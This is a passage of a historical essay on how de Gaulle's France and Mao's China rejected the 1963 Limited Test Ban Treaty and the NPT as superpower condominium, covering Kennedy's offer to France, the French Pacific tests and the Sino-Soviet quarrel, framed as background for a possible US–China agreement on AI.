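# How France and China Rejected US–Soviet Nuclear Arms Control as Superpower Rule, and What It Suggests for a US–China Agreement on AI

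## The two treaties and the charge made against them

In the 1960s the United States, the Soviet Union and Britain sponsored two treaties to limit nuclear weapons. The Limited Test Ban Treaty of 1963 (the test ban) forbids nuclear explosions in the atmosphere, in space and under water. The Treaty on the Non-Proliferation of Nuclear Weapons of 1968 (the NPT) separates the states that already had nuclear weapons from the states that promise never to acquire them. France under President Charles de Gaulle and the People's Republic of China under Mao Zedong refused both treaties and described them as a scheme by the two superpowers to keep their dominance. France and China joined the NPT in 1992 but have never joined the test ban.

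If the United States and China agreed on rules for the most capable AI systems, how would the major states left out describe the agreement, and how would they resist it? The nuclear record can help answer this only if we consider what each treaty would have required France and China to give up, which differed greatly between the two treaties.

### Why a state building a bomb needs tests

A nuclear weapon works or fails within about a millionth of a second, at temperatures and pressures that no laboratory of the 1960s could reproduce. Designers could do calculations and experiment on parts of a device, but they had to explode one to find out whether the whole device worked. According to a paper on the aims of nuclear testing, held in the Marshall Islands archive of the human-rights group ICAAD, theory and laboratory work bring some progress, which full-scale tests must then confirm. The need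 for testing is greater for a thermonuclear weapon (a hydrogen bomb), in which a fission explosion has to compress and ignite a separate stage of fusion fuel. States with mature arsenals also kept testing to make sure their warheads remained safe and reliable. CEA's *30 years for the Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty* (2026), an exhibition text from France's atomic energy commission, gives this as a purpose of testing up to 1996, when France replaced its tests with a simulation programme.

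A test ban therefore most restricts the countries that have tested least. *The Making of the Limited Test Ban Treaty, 1958-1963* (Burr and Montford, 2003), a collection of declassified US documents with commentary, reports that Soviet diplomats made this argument in talks with the West in the mid-1950s. They said a ban would raise a barrier to countries that did not yet have nuclear weapons. In the same collection, the physicist Hans Bethe, who advised the White House, assures the acting secretary of state in November 1958 that the United States has weapons of "every type in every yield". In *Draft Memorandum From Director of Central Intelligence McCone to Secretary of Defense*, McCone (1963) wrote a month before the treaty that a forceful ban would freeze nuclear weapons at their present status, apart from modest laboratory refinements and any gains made by cheating. He worried that the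 Soviets would keep their lead in very large warheads. By the same logic, a freeze would leave states without nuclear weapons still without them.

The treaty the three governments signed froze much less than that, because it left underground testing open. Underground tests are more expensive than open-air ones because engineers need a shaft or tunnel deep enough to contain the explosion, in rock that will not leak, with the instruments buried alongside the device. All of this becomes harder as the explosion gets bigger. A newcomer must meet that expense just to find out whether it has a weapon at all, whereas a state with a long record of open-air tests can spend the money on improving weapons it already has.

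The yearly figures in the Acronym Institute's *Estimated number of nuclear explosions, 16 July 1945*, which come from the Stockholm research institute SIPRI, add up to 300 American tests by the end of 1962 (excluding the bombs dropped on Hiroshima and Nagasaki), 221 Soviet, 23 British, 6 French and no Chinese. Only 2 of the Soviet tests were underground, compared with 89 of the American ones, so Moscow also had to change how it tested, but it already had the results of 219 atmospheric explosions. From 1964 onwards the two superpowers carried out nearly 1,200 more tests, all underground.

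The underground rule was not an absolute barrier. Some of Kennedy's advisers doubted that the treaty would stop anyone, since a new nuclear power could develop its weapons underground, but Burr and Montford report that they still thought it "worth a try". A fairly new programme could test underground, as France did 13 times in the Algerian Sahara between 1961 and 1966, by the CEA's count. But neither France nor China developed its hydrogen bomb through underground testing. The Acronym Institute's figures show that China's first eight tests, from 1964 to 1968, were all atmospheric, including that of its first hydrogen bomb, and that its first underground test came in 1969. France tested its own hydrogen bomb in 1968, when all five of its tests were atmospheric. Perhaps both countries could have developed hydrogen bombs with underground tests alone, later and at greater expense.

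### The test ban of 1963

The American, British and Soviet foreign ministers signed the test ban in Moscow on 5 August 1963. Other governments could sign from 8 August, and the treaty entered into force on 10 October, when the three sponsors deposited their ratifications, according to the official British print (FCDO's *Treaty banning Nuclear Weapon Tests in the Atmosphere, in Outer Space* (1964)). The treaty has five articles and fills two pages in the Centre for International Law's *1963 Treaty Banning Nuclear Weapon Tests in the Atmosphere, in Outer Space* (1963).

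Under Article I, each party promises not to set off nuclear explosions, whether as weapon tests or for any other purpose, in the atmosphere, in outer space or under water. Underground explosions remain lawful as long as no radioactive debris ends up outside the territory of the state that conducts them. A second paragraph forbids each party to cause, encourage or take any part in banned explosions by anyone else. This mattered even to states that stayed out of the treaty, because no signatory could lawfully help France or China to test in the open air.

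The debris condition looks strict, but the superpowers did not keep to it. After 1963, American and Soviet underground tests sometimes vented radioactive gas and particles that crossed international borders, according to the National Security Archive (2013), a Washington research institute that publishes declassified records. A State Department document in its collection describes a tacit "gentleman's agreement" between the two governments not to publicise such incidents.

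Under Article II, an amendment needs the approval of a majority of all parties, including all three sponsors, whom the text calls the "Original Parties". Washington, London and Moscow can therefore each block a change that every other member wants, a power that no later member has. Under Article III, any state may join at any time, and the same three governments hold the deposited documents. Article IV makes the treaty permanent but lets a party leave on three months' notice if extraordinary events have jeopardized its supreme interests.

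The articles contain no inspection system, because the sponsors had argued for years about inspectors on Soviet soil and had settled for a ban they could monitor from outside. The treaty also does not limit how many weapons a state may build or keep. The preamble declares the aim of ending all tests "for all time" and names general and complete disarmament as the principal goal, but it sets no date for either.

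The central prohibition is legally the same for everyone, so the United States is barred from testing in the atmosphere just as Ghana is. The inequality lies in the amendment rule and, far more, in how far each state's testing had progressed when the treaty was signed. China had not yet tested a nuclear weapon and would go on to conduct 23 atmospheric tests. France would conduct 46 in the Pacific. Joining the treaty would have prohibited all of these tests.

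### The Non-Proliferation Treaty of 1968

The NPT opened for signature in London, Moscow and Washington on 1 July 1968 and entered into force in 1970. Unlike the other treaty, it sorts its members into two classes and gives each class its own duties. The wording below is from *Treaty on the Non-Proliferation of Nuclear Weapons (NPT)*, the text published by the UN Office for Disarmament Affairs (UNODA).

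Article I forbids nuclear-weapon states from transferring nuclear weapons, or control over them, "to any recipient whatsoever", and from helping non-nuclear-weapon states make or acquire them.

Article II is the matching promise from everyone else not to receive nuclear weapons, make them, or seek help in making them. A declassified American paper in the National Security Archive's collection describes these two articles as the core of the draft treaty.

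Article III requires non-nuclear-weapon states to accept safeguards (accounting and inspection by the International Atomic Energy Agency) on all the nuclear material in their peaceful activities, to verify that none of it goes into weapons. It places no such requirement on the nuclear-weapon states' own facilities, but it forbids every party to export nuclear material or the equipment for producing it to a non-nuclear-weapon state unless safeguards apply there.

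Articles IV and VI set out what the non-nuclear states receive in return. Article IV affirms an "inalienable right" to peaceful nuclear energy and commits all parties to the fullest possible exchange of equipment and knowledge. Article VI commits every party to negotiate "in good faith" on ending the arms race at an early date and on nuclear disarmament, but it sets no deadline and doesn't list any weapons to give up. A non-nuclear state therefore accepts a specific prohibition that inspectors can check, in exchange for a promise of talks whose fulfilment is much harder to judge.

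A state's obligations depend on its class, which Article IX(3) determines by date. A nuclear-weapon state is one that "manufactured and exploded" a nuclear weapon or other nuclear explosive device before 1 January 1967. Only the United States, the Soviet Union, Britain, France (in 1960) and China (in 1964) had done so by then. India first tested in 1974, so it could join only by giving up the weapon. Changing the date would require an amendment, and Article VIII gives a veto over amendments to every nuclear-weapon state in the treaty and every other party on the International Atomic Energy Agency's board at the time.

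The 1963 test ban would have restricted France and China, but the NPT offered them privileged status. If they had signed it in 1968, they could have kept their nuclear weapons, continued building and testing more, refused inspections at home, and vetoed any change to the rules, while nearly every potential rival promised not to acquire such weapons. In return, they would have had to promise not to spread the bomb, accept some limits on exports, and negotiate on disarmament. Both countries still refused to sign and stayed out of the treaty until 1992.

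The two refusals are therefore not equally strong evidence of a sincere objection to superpower rule. A government has an obvious reason to reject a treaty that would stop its weapons programme, so any principle it cites might not be its real motive. Rejecting a treaty written largely to its advantage is harder to explain. Either the government meant some of what it said about the superpowers, or it had other interests that are not apparent from the treaty's text.

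### What the charge of condominium claimed

In international law, a condominium is a territory that two states govern together, as Britain and France did in the New Hebrides in the Pacific. Critics of the superpowers applied the word to the whole world, charging that Washington and Moscow were running world affairs together despite their public hostility. This goes further than the complaint of superpower hypocrisy, which is how Burr and Montford sum up the French and Chinese view of the test ban. The complaint of hypocrisy was that the superpowers forbade others to do what they had done themselves, and the charge of condominium added that these two supposed enemies did so jointly and on purpose.

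The charge against these treaties was that the two superpowers had written them together, that the duties fell unequally on everyone else, and that the purpose was to preserve the superpowers' rank. One of these claims can be true while another is false, and each needs its own kind of evidence.

The treaty texts only partly show who was behind the treaties. Both name three governments as depositaries, so anyone who calls them two-power treaties has to explain Britain's role, which requires the record of the negotiations. The texts alone are stronger evidence of unequal duties. The NPT explicitly assigns different duties to different states, and the test ban imposes one rule that burdened some states far more than others.

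The intention behind the treaties is the hardest part of the charge to judge. In March 1963 Kennedy told reporters that he could see 15, 20 or 25 nations having nuclear weapons in the 1970s, and that he regarded this as "the greatest possible danger and hazard". His officials also wanted a treaty that would curb or at least isolate China, whose bomb they believed would reduce American influence in Asia. Kennedy's government seems to have both sincerely feared nuclear war in a world with many nuclear states and wanted to preserve American dominance. Either motive would have led to much the same articles, so the wording of the treaties is not evidence for one over the other.

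### The dates for France and China

The table shows how long each country continued testing, which treaties it joined and when. The dates of the first tests come from the Arms Control Association's *The Nuclear Testing Tally*. Sonicbomb, an enthusiasts' website and a weaker source than the others, gives the day of the French hydrogen bomb explosion, code-named Canopus. The Konrad-Adenauer-Stiftung, a German political foundation, gives the year of the Chinese one. The dates for the end of atmospheric testing come from the United Nations.

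France and China both stopped nuclear testing in 1996. France's last test was the sixth of a planned eight, in a series that had set off international protests and a boycott of French goods, according to the CTBTO's *Fifteenth anniversary of France's last nuclear test*. IRIS, a consortium of earthquake researchers, recorded at the time that China announced the end of its testing programme within hours of its final declared test.

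Eight weeks later both signed the Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty (CTBT), which would forbid all nuclear explosions, including underground ones. France ratified it in 1998. By CEA's count, 178 states had ratified it by early 2026, but it is not in force because 44 particular states must ratify it first, and nine of them, including China and the United States, have not.

Neither France nor the People's Republic of China has joined the 1963 test ban. (The rival Chinese government on Taiwan did sign and ratify it.)

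| | France | China |
|---|---|---|
| First nuclear test | 13 February 1960 | 16 October 1964 |
| First thermonuclear test | 24 August 1968 | 1967 |
| Last atmospheric test | 1974 | 1980 |
| Last declared test | 27 January 1996 | 29 July 1996 |
| NPT accession | August 1992 | 1992 |
| CTBT signature | 24 September 1996 | 24 September 1996 |
| 1963 test ban | Never joined | Never joined |

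## France and the ban on nuclear tests, 1963 to 1996

De Gaulle gave France's answer to the test ban treaty at a press conference in the Élysée Palace on 29 July 1963, a week before the three foreign ministers signed it in Moscow. According to Time's *Cold War*, a news report from that August, he spent two days at his country house studying questions he had received in advance, memorised his answers, and spoke for 80 minutes to a crowd of 900.

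### The argument of 29 July 1963

De Gaulle called it satisfactory that the three governments were giving up some of their own tests, according to the *Dépêche circulaire du Quai d'Orsay sur les expériences atomiques françaises* (1963), a French Foreign Ministry briefing sent to every French embassy that October. But he added that the agreement changed nothing about "the terrible threat" that the nuclear weapons of "the two rivals" posed to the world, because it took no weapon away from either of them. Time quotes him calling the agreement so innocuous that it "cannot inconvenience anybody, and in any case, not us". He said France would go on acquiring "the means of immeasurable destruction possessed by the other powers". If it gave up the nuclear force it was still building, he argued, it would no longer control its own security and independence.

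This argument depends on a premise that the treaty's defenders did not share. Someone can agree that a test ban does not reduce the American and Soviet arsenals and still think that one more arsenal makes the world more dangerous. De Gaulle's answer depended on his belief that France could not leave decisions about its survival to another government, however friendly. Pierre Messmer, his armed forces minister, explained in an interview for WGBH's *War and Peace in the Nuclear Age* that for de Gaulle national independence meant controlling the command of one's own forces. De Gaulle also thought in terms of rank. In CEA's *La dissuasion nucléaire française depuis De Gaulle* (2025), the head of the Charles de Gaulle foundation quotes his 1958 remark that powers were increasingly falling into two categories, those with bombs and rockets and the others.

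In the October briefing, the foreign ministry listed its objections to the treaty for diplomats to use. The treaty did not require anyone to destroy any category of weapon, limit it or open it to inspection. It let the nuclear powers enlarge their stocks and improve their weapons through underground tests. The Americans already acknowledged having "tens of thousands" of warheads, and Kennedy had announced that he would keep the Johnston Island test site ready in case he needed to resume atmospheric tests. The ministry concluded that the treaty's most obvious effect was to fix the American and Soviet arsenals at their current level. That conclusion is inconsistent with its complaint that both states could keep improving and enlarging them.

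France already held this position in 1961, when the foreign minister, Couve de Murville (1961), told his ambassador in Washington that France could not consider ending its tests unless the existing stocks were converted to peaceful uses. In February 1962 de Gaulle replied to the British prime minister, Harold Macmillan, that France meant to continue testing, and Couve de Murville (1962) passed the reply on to the same ambassador. In March 1963 the French Foreign Ministry (1963) held that a halt to testing was not really a disarmament measure, because it left the stocks of bombs and fissile material as they were.

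This consistency shows that the argument was not an excuse made up in July. It is weaker evidence that the argument was France's real motive, because France's interest in testing was at least as old. *La France entre dans le cercle des puissances nucléaires*, an article on the military-history site Theatrum Belli, reports that de Gaulle told US Secretary of State John Foster Dulles in July 1958 that France was determined to have the bomb.

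As an alternative, Time reports, he suggested a conference of the four nuclear powers on "practical" measures, such as dismantling the missiles and aircraft that carry nuclear weapons. France had proposed eliminating these delivery vehicles in 1959 at the United Nations, arguing that the stocks of warheads had grown too large for anyone to hope to track them all down. This argument has some merit, since a warhead is easier to hide than a bomber and its airfield.

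Time's reporter thought de Gaulle knew the proposal had almost no chance of happening. By October the foreign ministry was describing it only as a hint that France might propose some measures. The proposal would also have required France to give up very little. CEA dates the first alert of the French nuclear bomber force to 1964, so in July 1963 France had no operational force to dismantle, while the United States and the Soviet Union had large ones. A four-power conference would also have given France a seat at the negotiations, which it did not have in Moscow.

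When de Gaulle objected to the superpowers settling matters for others, he was mostly objecting to another proposal the Soviets had raised in the same talks, a non-aggression pact between NATO and the Soviet-led Warsaw Pact. He complained of "separate negotiations between the Anglo-Saxons and the Soviets" without the Europeans. He recalled the 1945 Yalta conference, which in his view had settled the fate of Eastern Europe, and said France would not agree to an arrangement "carried out above her head".

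When de Gaulle spoke about the test ban, he called the two powers rivals. He had described them similarly in April 1961, when *Press Conference in Paris by General de Gaulle* (de Gaulle, 1961) recorded him speaking of a fierce nuclear competition between the Anglo-Saxons and the Soviets. So his recorded objection to the test ban was mainly that it left the balance of power unequal. But his speech about the test ban also included the charge of condominium, and his listeners could easily apply that charge to the treaty. His vocabulary encouraged them to, because it reduced the treaty's three sponsors to two sides. The Spectator's *Presidential Question Marks* observed that he acknowledged a second Western power in Moscow only by occasionally using the word "Anglo-Saxon".

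Later he mocked the governments that had signed, saying in a remark quoted in Time's *France* that many had agreed to the treaty because "they lack the means to carry out the tests". He said it was a little like asking someone not to swim across the Channel. Most of them did lack the means. None of the 28 countries on Time's August list of governments that had agreed to sign had nuclear weapons, and the magazine expected that only a handful ever would. But the list included Israel, which Time reported was working on a bomb, and India, which tested a nuclear device in 1974, underground as the treaty required.

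### Kennedy's offer

Kennedy had tried to prevent this refusal. The United States had plenty of test data, so it could in principle give France what it had learned, and France would not need its own tests.

The U.S. State Department's *Editorial Note* describes the first U.S. approach to France, in June 1963. Washington instructed Charles Bohlen, its ambassador in Paris, to tell Couve de Murville that if a test ban came within reach, the three Western nuclear powers should consult closely, and that it would be necessary "to take account of the needs of France". Bohlen added, speaking only for himself, that if joining the ban meant giving up technical advances, the United States would be prepared to discuss how it might help France. Couve de Murville said he found this interesting.

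De Gaulle had already publicly rejected one American nuclear offer in January 1963. At Nassau the previous month, Kennedy had agreed to supply Britain with Polaris missiles for its submarines if Britain assigned the force to NATO, with an exception for supreme national interests. He had then offered France the same deal. Time, citing the weekly Paris-Match, reported that de Gaulle told his ministers France could not accept Polaris and also pursue its own national effort. He added that "the American interest is not always the French interest".

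In July, Kennedy's advisers disagreed about whether to make France a second offer. George Ball, the under secretary of state, was the main opponent. McCone (1963) noted in *Memorandum for the Record* that Ball had "a pretty stiff neck" about the whole French problem and didn't want to make any concessions. In *Memorandum from Ball to President Kennedy, July 22*, Ball first set out the case for an offer. As he described it, supporters argued that de Gaulle would sign the treaty only if he received the technology he would otherwise get from testing, and that if he kept testing, Moscow would have an excuse to leave. They also argued that it was unfair to stop the French from perfecting their weapons when the United States had helped the British, and that the Nassau offer had already shown Washington was willing to help France.

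Ball thought these arguments had weight but that the dangers were greater. Moscow wanted the treaty, he wrote, and was unlikely to abandon it over a French test, which would mostly bring condemnation on France. Moscow would react much more strongly if the United States gave France the results that testing would have produced, partly because China would then demand the same help from the Soviets. He also expected that West Germany would have to accept never having nuclear weapons while its neighbour got American help, and that poorer countries would see hypocrisy. China, he predicted, would use it as propaganda that white Western nations shared the bomb only with each other. Ball, a senior American official, was conceding in secret that the accusation of unequal treatment would be hard to answer if the offer went ahead.

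Ball's main objection was to the French bomb itself. He believed de Gaulle wanted "to be able to frustrate American policy" by having a force he could use when Washington chose not to use its own. If Kennedy still wanted to make an offer, Ball argued, his first letter should say that France would have to assign its nuclear force to NATO on terms at least as firm as those for the British Polaris missiles. If Kennedy hid this condition, Ball warned, de Gaulle would later feel, or pretend to feel, "that the perfidious Anglo-Saxons have tried to do him in again".

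Kennedy made the offer without spelling out its terms. The U.S. State Department's *Memorandum of Conference With President Kennedy* records a White House meeting in the days before the letter went out, at which he and his advisers decided not to make the wording on nuclear help more precise. Bohlen had asked for more precision because he worried that the wording's "fuzziness" would cause trouble if the help turned out to be narrow. They also cut a sentence about not dismaying the allies. McGeorge Bundy, the national security adviser, explained to the British that Kennedy thought any mention of allies would be "a red rag to the General".

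Kennedy's letter reached the Élysée on 25 July, the day the negotiators initialled the treaty. In *Letter From President Kennedy to President de Gaulle*, he asked de Gaulle to put off a final decision until the three Western governments had talked. He acknowledged that France would lose one way of learning about nuclear weapons if it signed. He wrote that the United States was willing to "explore alternatives" that might make French tests in the atmosphere, in space and under water unnecessary. He did not say what information France would get or what it would have to do in return, and he warned that there were political and technical problems to solve.

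Macmillan also wrote to de Gaulle on 25 July. A week later he told the House of Commons that he had not had a reply, according to Hansard (1963). By then de Gaulle had held his press conference.

The condition for American nuclear help became public at Kennedy's press conference on 1 August. NZPA-Reuter's *U.S. May Offer Nuclear Assistance To France* reported a strong hint that he would provide help if France cooperated in NATO's nuclear defence. He also said he recognised France as a nuclear power. *Time* understood him to be offering American know-how if France accepted some form of multilateral deterrent, meaning a nuclear force that the allies would share. A week later Ball (1963), in *A Further Nuclear Offer to General De Gaulle*, again advised against helping France and suggested that de Gaulle would accept help only without political conditions.

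We therefore have to infer de Gaulle's reasons for declining from what he said about Nassau and independence. He wanted a bomb so that France could decide for itself when to use it. The Americans offered to help him build one on the condition that he put it under NATO, which in his view defeated the purpose. In Time magazine's view, he also didn't want to owe the United States anything.

The exchange shows that de Gaulle would not give up national control of his nuclear force for technical help. Kennedy never offered the test data without conditions, so it is not known whether de Gaulle would have signed the treaty in return. If Kennedy had done so and de Gaulle had still refused, that would be good evidence that he objected to the treaty on principle and was not merely protecting his weapons programme.

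### From the Sahara to Polynesia

France moved its tests for reasons unrelated to the treaty. It had tested in the Algerian Sahara since 1960, but Algeria became independent in July 1962, and under the Évian accords that ended the war France could not stay at the Saharan sites for long. On 27 July 1962, a year before de Gaulle's press conference, the defence council decided to build a new test site in Polynesia, according to a footnote to the October briefing. The government had therefore committed itself to a Pacific test programme before the treaty, and signing would have meant redesigning that programme for underground explosions.

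The foreign ministry expected a campaign against the Pacific tests and told its diplomats how to respond. They could say that the French programme was tiny next to the American and Soviet ones and resembled, at most, the British one, which had not caused such an outcry. They could add that France had good reason to be careful, since 30,000 of its nationals lived in the islands. If Australians complained, the diplomats might mention that the Australian town of Watson was about 100 kilometres from Britain's test site at Maralinga. The ministry also said plainly that the government considered it a duty to have the modern weapons that other countries had.

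France's first test at Moruroa atoll took place on 2 July 1966, according to Damoclès' *Des décennies de mensonges et de désinformation* (2015), a campaign group's anniversary article. On 24 August 1968, France tested its hydrogen bomb over the neighbouring atoll of Fangataufa, with a yield of about 2.6 megatons, more than 150 times that of the Hiroshima bomb. The United States did not set off an explosion that large underground until 1971, after many years of practice. Because France had refused the 1963 test ban treaty, it could test the full weapon in the open air less than five years after the treaty entered into force.

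Ball correctly predicted that Moscow would stay in the treaty if France tested. He also predicted that de Gaulle would find it harder and harder to hold out against pressure from France's European neighbours and its former colonies in Africa. Some pressure did come, including at home, but it did not change the government's policy. In the Assemblée nationale, a deputy regretted, to applause from Socialist and centrist members, that France and Communist China were the only great powers not to have signed. He admitted that the agreement somewhat enshrined the superiority of the two giants, but still saw it as an important step towards peace.

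### How France stopped without joining

The most determined opposition came from Australia and New Zealand. Both had joined the test ban treaty, but it did not bind France, which had not accepted it. In May 1973 they therefore took France to the International Court of Justice under general international law. They argued that radioactive fallout on their territory violated their sovereignty, and that the tests interfered with ships and aircraft on and over the high seas. Australia also argued that atmospheric testing had become unlawful for every state.

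France refused to appear, arguing that the court had no jurisdiction because France's 1966 acceptance of its authority excluded matters of national defence. In June 1973 the court issued an interim order that, while the case continued, France should avoid tests that deposited fallout on the two countries. France tested that summer anyway, and New Zealand sent a frigate with a cabinet minister on board to the test area in protest. In January 1974 France withdrew its general acceptance of the court's jurisdiction, and that summer it carried out another series of atmospheric tests.

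But in June 1974 the office of the new president, Valéry Giscard d'Estaing, announced that France would be able to move to underground explosions once that series was over. Giscard and his ministers repeated this several times in the following months. In December the court ruled that these statements were legally binding. It reasoned that a government takes on an obligation when it publicly declares what it will do and intends to be bound by it, even if no other state signs or gives anything in return. Since France had promised to stop testing in the atmosphere, the court held that there was no longer a dispute to decide, and it never ruled on whether the tests had been lawful. Several judges dissented because Australia and New Zealand had wanted a ruling on that question.

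France thus came under nearly the same obligation as a party to the test ban, at least for the atmosphere, without accepting a treaty that others had written. The treaty's three sponsors had no veto over the terms of France's obligation. This may partly explain why France never joined the test ban afterwards, when joining would have required it to give up almost nothing.

France said it was ending atmospheric tests because its weapons programme had advanced far enough. It had tested its hydrogen bomb and could do the remaining tests underground. France defied the court's interim order in two successive summers, which suggests that the lawsuit did not determine when it stopped. Protest may have made the government keener to finish, but the sequence of events is not enough to tell. The court's clearer contribution was to make France's stated plans legally binding.

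From 1975 France carried out nearly 150 nuclear tests beneath its Polynesian atolls. President François Mitterrand suspended testing in April 1992. His successor, Jacques Chirac, announced in June 1995 that France would carry out one last series, and protests resumed on a much larger scale than in the 1970s. In September rioters in Tahiti set fire to the airport terminal. New Zealand returned to the International Court, which had said in 1974 that it could do so if France broke its promise to stop atmospheric tests. The court dismissed its request because the new tests were underground.

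That August, before the first explosion, France had told the disarmament conference in Geneva that the series would be its last. The Moscow Times' *France Says Nuclear Tests Will Be Last* reports that the French ambassador, Gérard Errera, also said the comprehensive ban under negotiation should cover all nuclear blasts. France hoped to sign it in the autumn of 1996. Errera noted that Chirac had declared his support for such a ban when he announced the new tests. So France had already decided to stop before the worst of the protests, though the protests may have helped to cut the series from eight tests to six. France then began dismantling the test site, asked the International Atomic Energy Agency to examine it, and signed the CTBT in September 1996.

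The CTBT met one of France's 1963 objections by banning underground tests, which the 1963 treaty had allowed, but it did not meet the main one. Like the earlier treaty, it removes no warheads from any arsenal, so by the foreign ministry's reasoning in 1963 it isn't a disarmament measure. France's own situation had changed more. In the October 1963 briefing, the ministry had observed that the Americans and Soviets could safely stop testing in the atmosphere because they had already tested so much. By 1996 France had carried out about 200 tests and was preparing to rely on simulation, so it could safely stop too.

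## China and the ban on nuclear tests, 1963 to 1996

On 31 July 1963, two days after de Gaulle's press conference, the Chinese government called the test ban treaty "a big fraud to fool the people of the world" (*Communist China's Attitude Towards Nuclear Tests*, China Quarterly, 1965). De Gaulle had dismissed the treaty as harmless and spoken of the superpowers as rivals, but China's leaders thought it was harmful and accused Moscow of joining Washington against them.

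### The statement of 31 July 1963

China objected to the treaty because it let the United States go on testing underground, building weapons and stationing them abroad, while a country without the bomb gave up the easiest way to develop one. The *Statement of the Government of the People's Republic of China* (1964), issued on the day of China's first nuclear test, repeated the government's 1963 complaint that the treaty tried to consolidate the nuclear monopoly of its three signatories and to "tie up the hands and feet of all peace-loving countries". This count of three left out France, which had been testing since 1960.

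China used earlier Soviet statements against Moscow. When the United States and Britain proposed a similar partial ban in August 1962, the Soviet delegate in Geneva, Vasily Kuznetsov, objected that legalising underground tests would give the West a one-sided military advantage. The Chinese government quoted him and recalled a similar remark made in 1961 by the Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, according to the CIA's *Survey of Communist Bloc Broadcasts* (1963). Kuznetsov had a point, since the Americans had far more experience of testing underground. Moscow gave only a weak explanation for its change of mind, replying that science and technology were developing "tempestuously", so what was unacceptable yesterday might prove useful today.

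On 5 September the Chinese premier, Zhou Enlai, explained the charge of fraud to a delegation from Kenya. In the Chinese record held by the Wilson Center Digital Archive (1963), he said that a country without nuclear weapons could now either obey, sign and tie its own hands, or refuse. If it refused, the United States would blackmail it with nuclear weapons and call it a warmonger. He also claimed that countries that had signed could no longer oppose American testing, but the treaty doesn't forbid criticism of underground tests. He may have meant that the Soviet Union had stopped criticising them after it signed.

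The treaty also did not directly constrain China, because China had not signed it. In *Soviet Attitude Toward Chinese Communist Acquisition Of A Nuclear-Weapons Capability*, Hughes (1963), the head of the State Department's intelligence bureau, judged that the treaty did not slow the Chinese programme but cast "some onus" on Beijing for pursuing it. So the treaty mostly made testing more politically damaging, which still mattered to a government that wanted to lead the poorer countries of Asia and Africa.

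China proposed instead that all countries abolish nuclear weapons. Zhou sent the plan to the world's heads of government in a letter of 2 August, which the official weekly Peking Review (1963) printed. All countries would declare that they would not use, export, import, manufacture, test or stockpile nuclear weapons. They would destroy all nuclear weapons and the means of delivering them, and disband every establishment that researched, tested or made them.

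Four measures would come first:

- Countries would dismantle all military bases on foreign soil and bring home any nuclear weapons they kept abroad.
- They would set up nuclear-free zones in Central Europe, Africa, Latin America, and the Asian and Pacific region, the last of which would include the United States, the Soviet Union, China and Japan.
- They would stop all trade in nuclear weapons and in the technical data for making them.
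- They would end all nuclear tests, including underground ones.

A conference of all the world's heads of government would then discuss both the final goal and these first steps.

The plan would have burdened the countries very unevenly. China had no nuclear weapons at home or abroad, while the United States had bases and nuclear forces along much of the Chinese coast. A Pacific zone that included the two superpowers would have required them to disarm at home, at least in part, as a preliminary step. But the fourth measure would have demanded a lot of China, which would have had to give up testing before its first test. The proposal contained no inspections or dates.

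### Why the anger fell on Moscow

China named three nuclear powers but said little about Britain, which Zhou dismissed to the Kenyans as a follower of the United States. The Soviet Union was supposed to be China's ally, but on 3 August the party newspaper, People's Daily, called its new relationship with the United States "a U.S.-Soviet alliance against China pure and simple". A broadcast quoted in Time went further, saying the Soviet leaders wanted to keep a monopoly of nuclear weapons and "lord it over the socialist camp". China was making the charge of condominium far more directly than de Gaulle had when he spoke about the test ban.

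Chinese editors looked for signs of the new friendship. People's Daily printed a photograph of Khrushchev embracing the American negotiator, Averell Harriman. The official news agency reported that the band played Gershwin's "Love Walked In" when Khrushchev entered a Kremlin reception with the American and British foreign ministers.

The grievance behind this went back six years, to 15 October 1957, when the Soviet Union agreed to help China build nuclear weapons. Shen and Xia (2012), in *Between Aid and Restriction*, a history based on Chinese and Russian archives, argue that Khrushchev was repaying Mao for backing him after rivals in Moscow tried to remove him that June. Soviet help covered uranium enrichment, plutonium reprocessing, warhead design and missiles, and Moscow promised a teaching model of an atomic bomb. According to the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists (2024), Moscow also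 promised a sample of a more powerful "layer-cake" bomb, which uses some fusion fuel to boost an atomic explosion.

The model never arrived. China claimed that on 20 June 1959 the Soviet government "unilaterally tore up" the agreement. By August 1960 the last Soviet nuclear advisers had gone home, and many projects stalled for lack of equipment, designs or expertise.

The Chinese government kept this quarrel secret until 15 August 1963, when it published the date of the cancellation and called the decision a gift to President Eisenhower, whom Khrushchev visited in September 1959. The Soviet government did not deny that it had refused to give China the bomb, but complained that China was revealing defence secrets and distorting the facts.

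Shen and Xia give other reasons for the reversal. In the summer of 1958, without consulting Moscow, China shelled Jinmen, an island held by the rival government on Taiwan, and Khrushchev began to fear that Mao was too belligerent to be trusted with nuclear weapons. China then failed to hand over a captured American missile that Soviet engineers wanted to study. Khrushchev's position at home was also secure by 1959, so he needed Mao less.

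But Soviet dealings with Washington probably played some part. *Brief Analysis of the propagandist statements on disarmament and nuclear-free zone* (Sinha, 1964), by an Indian foreign ministry official, lists the Soviet-American talks on stopping the spread of nuclear weapons as one of three reasons the agreement broke down. Hughes found that Soviet policy had been contradictory from the start. Less than a month before Moscow promised China a bomb, it had proposed at the United Nations that the nuclear powers agree not to place such weapons at the disposal of other states.

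In August 1962 the Soviet government told Beijing about American proposals to limit the spread of nuclear weapons. China replied with three memoranda, the last in June 1963, warning that it would not tolerate a Soviet-American treaty that took away its right to arm itself against the United States. China was therefore defending its right to the bomb well before it saw the text of the test ban, much as France had defended its tests since 1961.

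### Moscow's reply

The two governments traded statements for seven weeks. Moscow answered on 3 August and Beijing replied on 15 August. Moscow issued another statement on 21 August, Beijing on 1 September, and Moscow again on 21 September. The Soviet government's *A Reply to Peking* (1963), an English edition of the 21 September statement, gives Moscow's case at length, and much of it is strong.

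The Soviet government defended the treaty partly on health grounds, saying that each new series of atmospheric tests endangered the health and lives of hundreds of thousands of people and that the treaty would stop the contamination. The charge of monopoly doesn't refute this argument, because fallout harms people whichever countries the treaty favors.

Moscow also said that China did not need a bomb because Soviet weapons already protected it. It argued that Soviet nuclear forces could wipe out any state or coalition that attacked the socialist countries, and that a Chinese bomb would make no material difference to their defence. Mao had apparently agreed in September 1958, when, according to the Soviet government, he said that China "need not organise the production of such weapons", which were very costly. The Soviet government asked whether Soviet power had weakened since then. In the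 August statement, as reported in NZPA-Reuter's *China's Economy Not Ready For Atom Bombs*, it added that the Chinese leaders could make their rude attacks only because Soviet might kept China safe.

If Mao did say this, he said it while the 1957 agreement was still in force and he could expect Soviet help building a bomb. In May of the same year, his foreign minister, Chen Yi, had told German correspondents that China would make atomic bombs. Shen and Xia conclude that Mao had intended from the start to use Soviet nuclear aid for military purposes.

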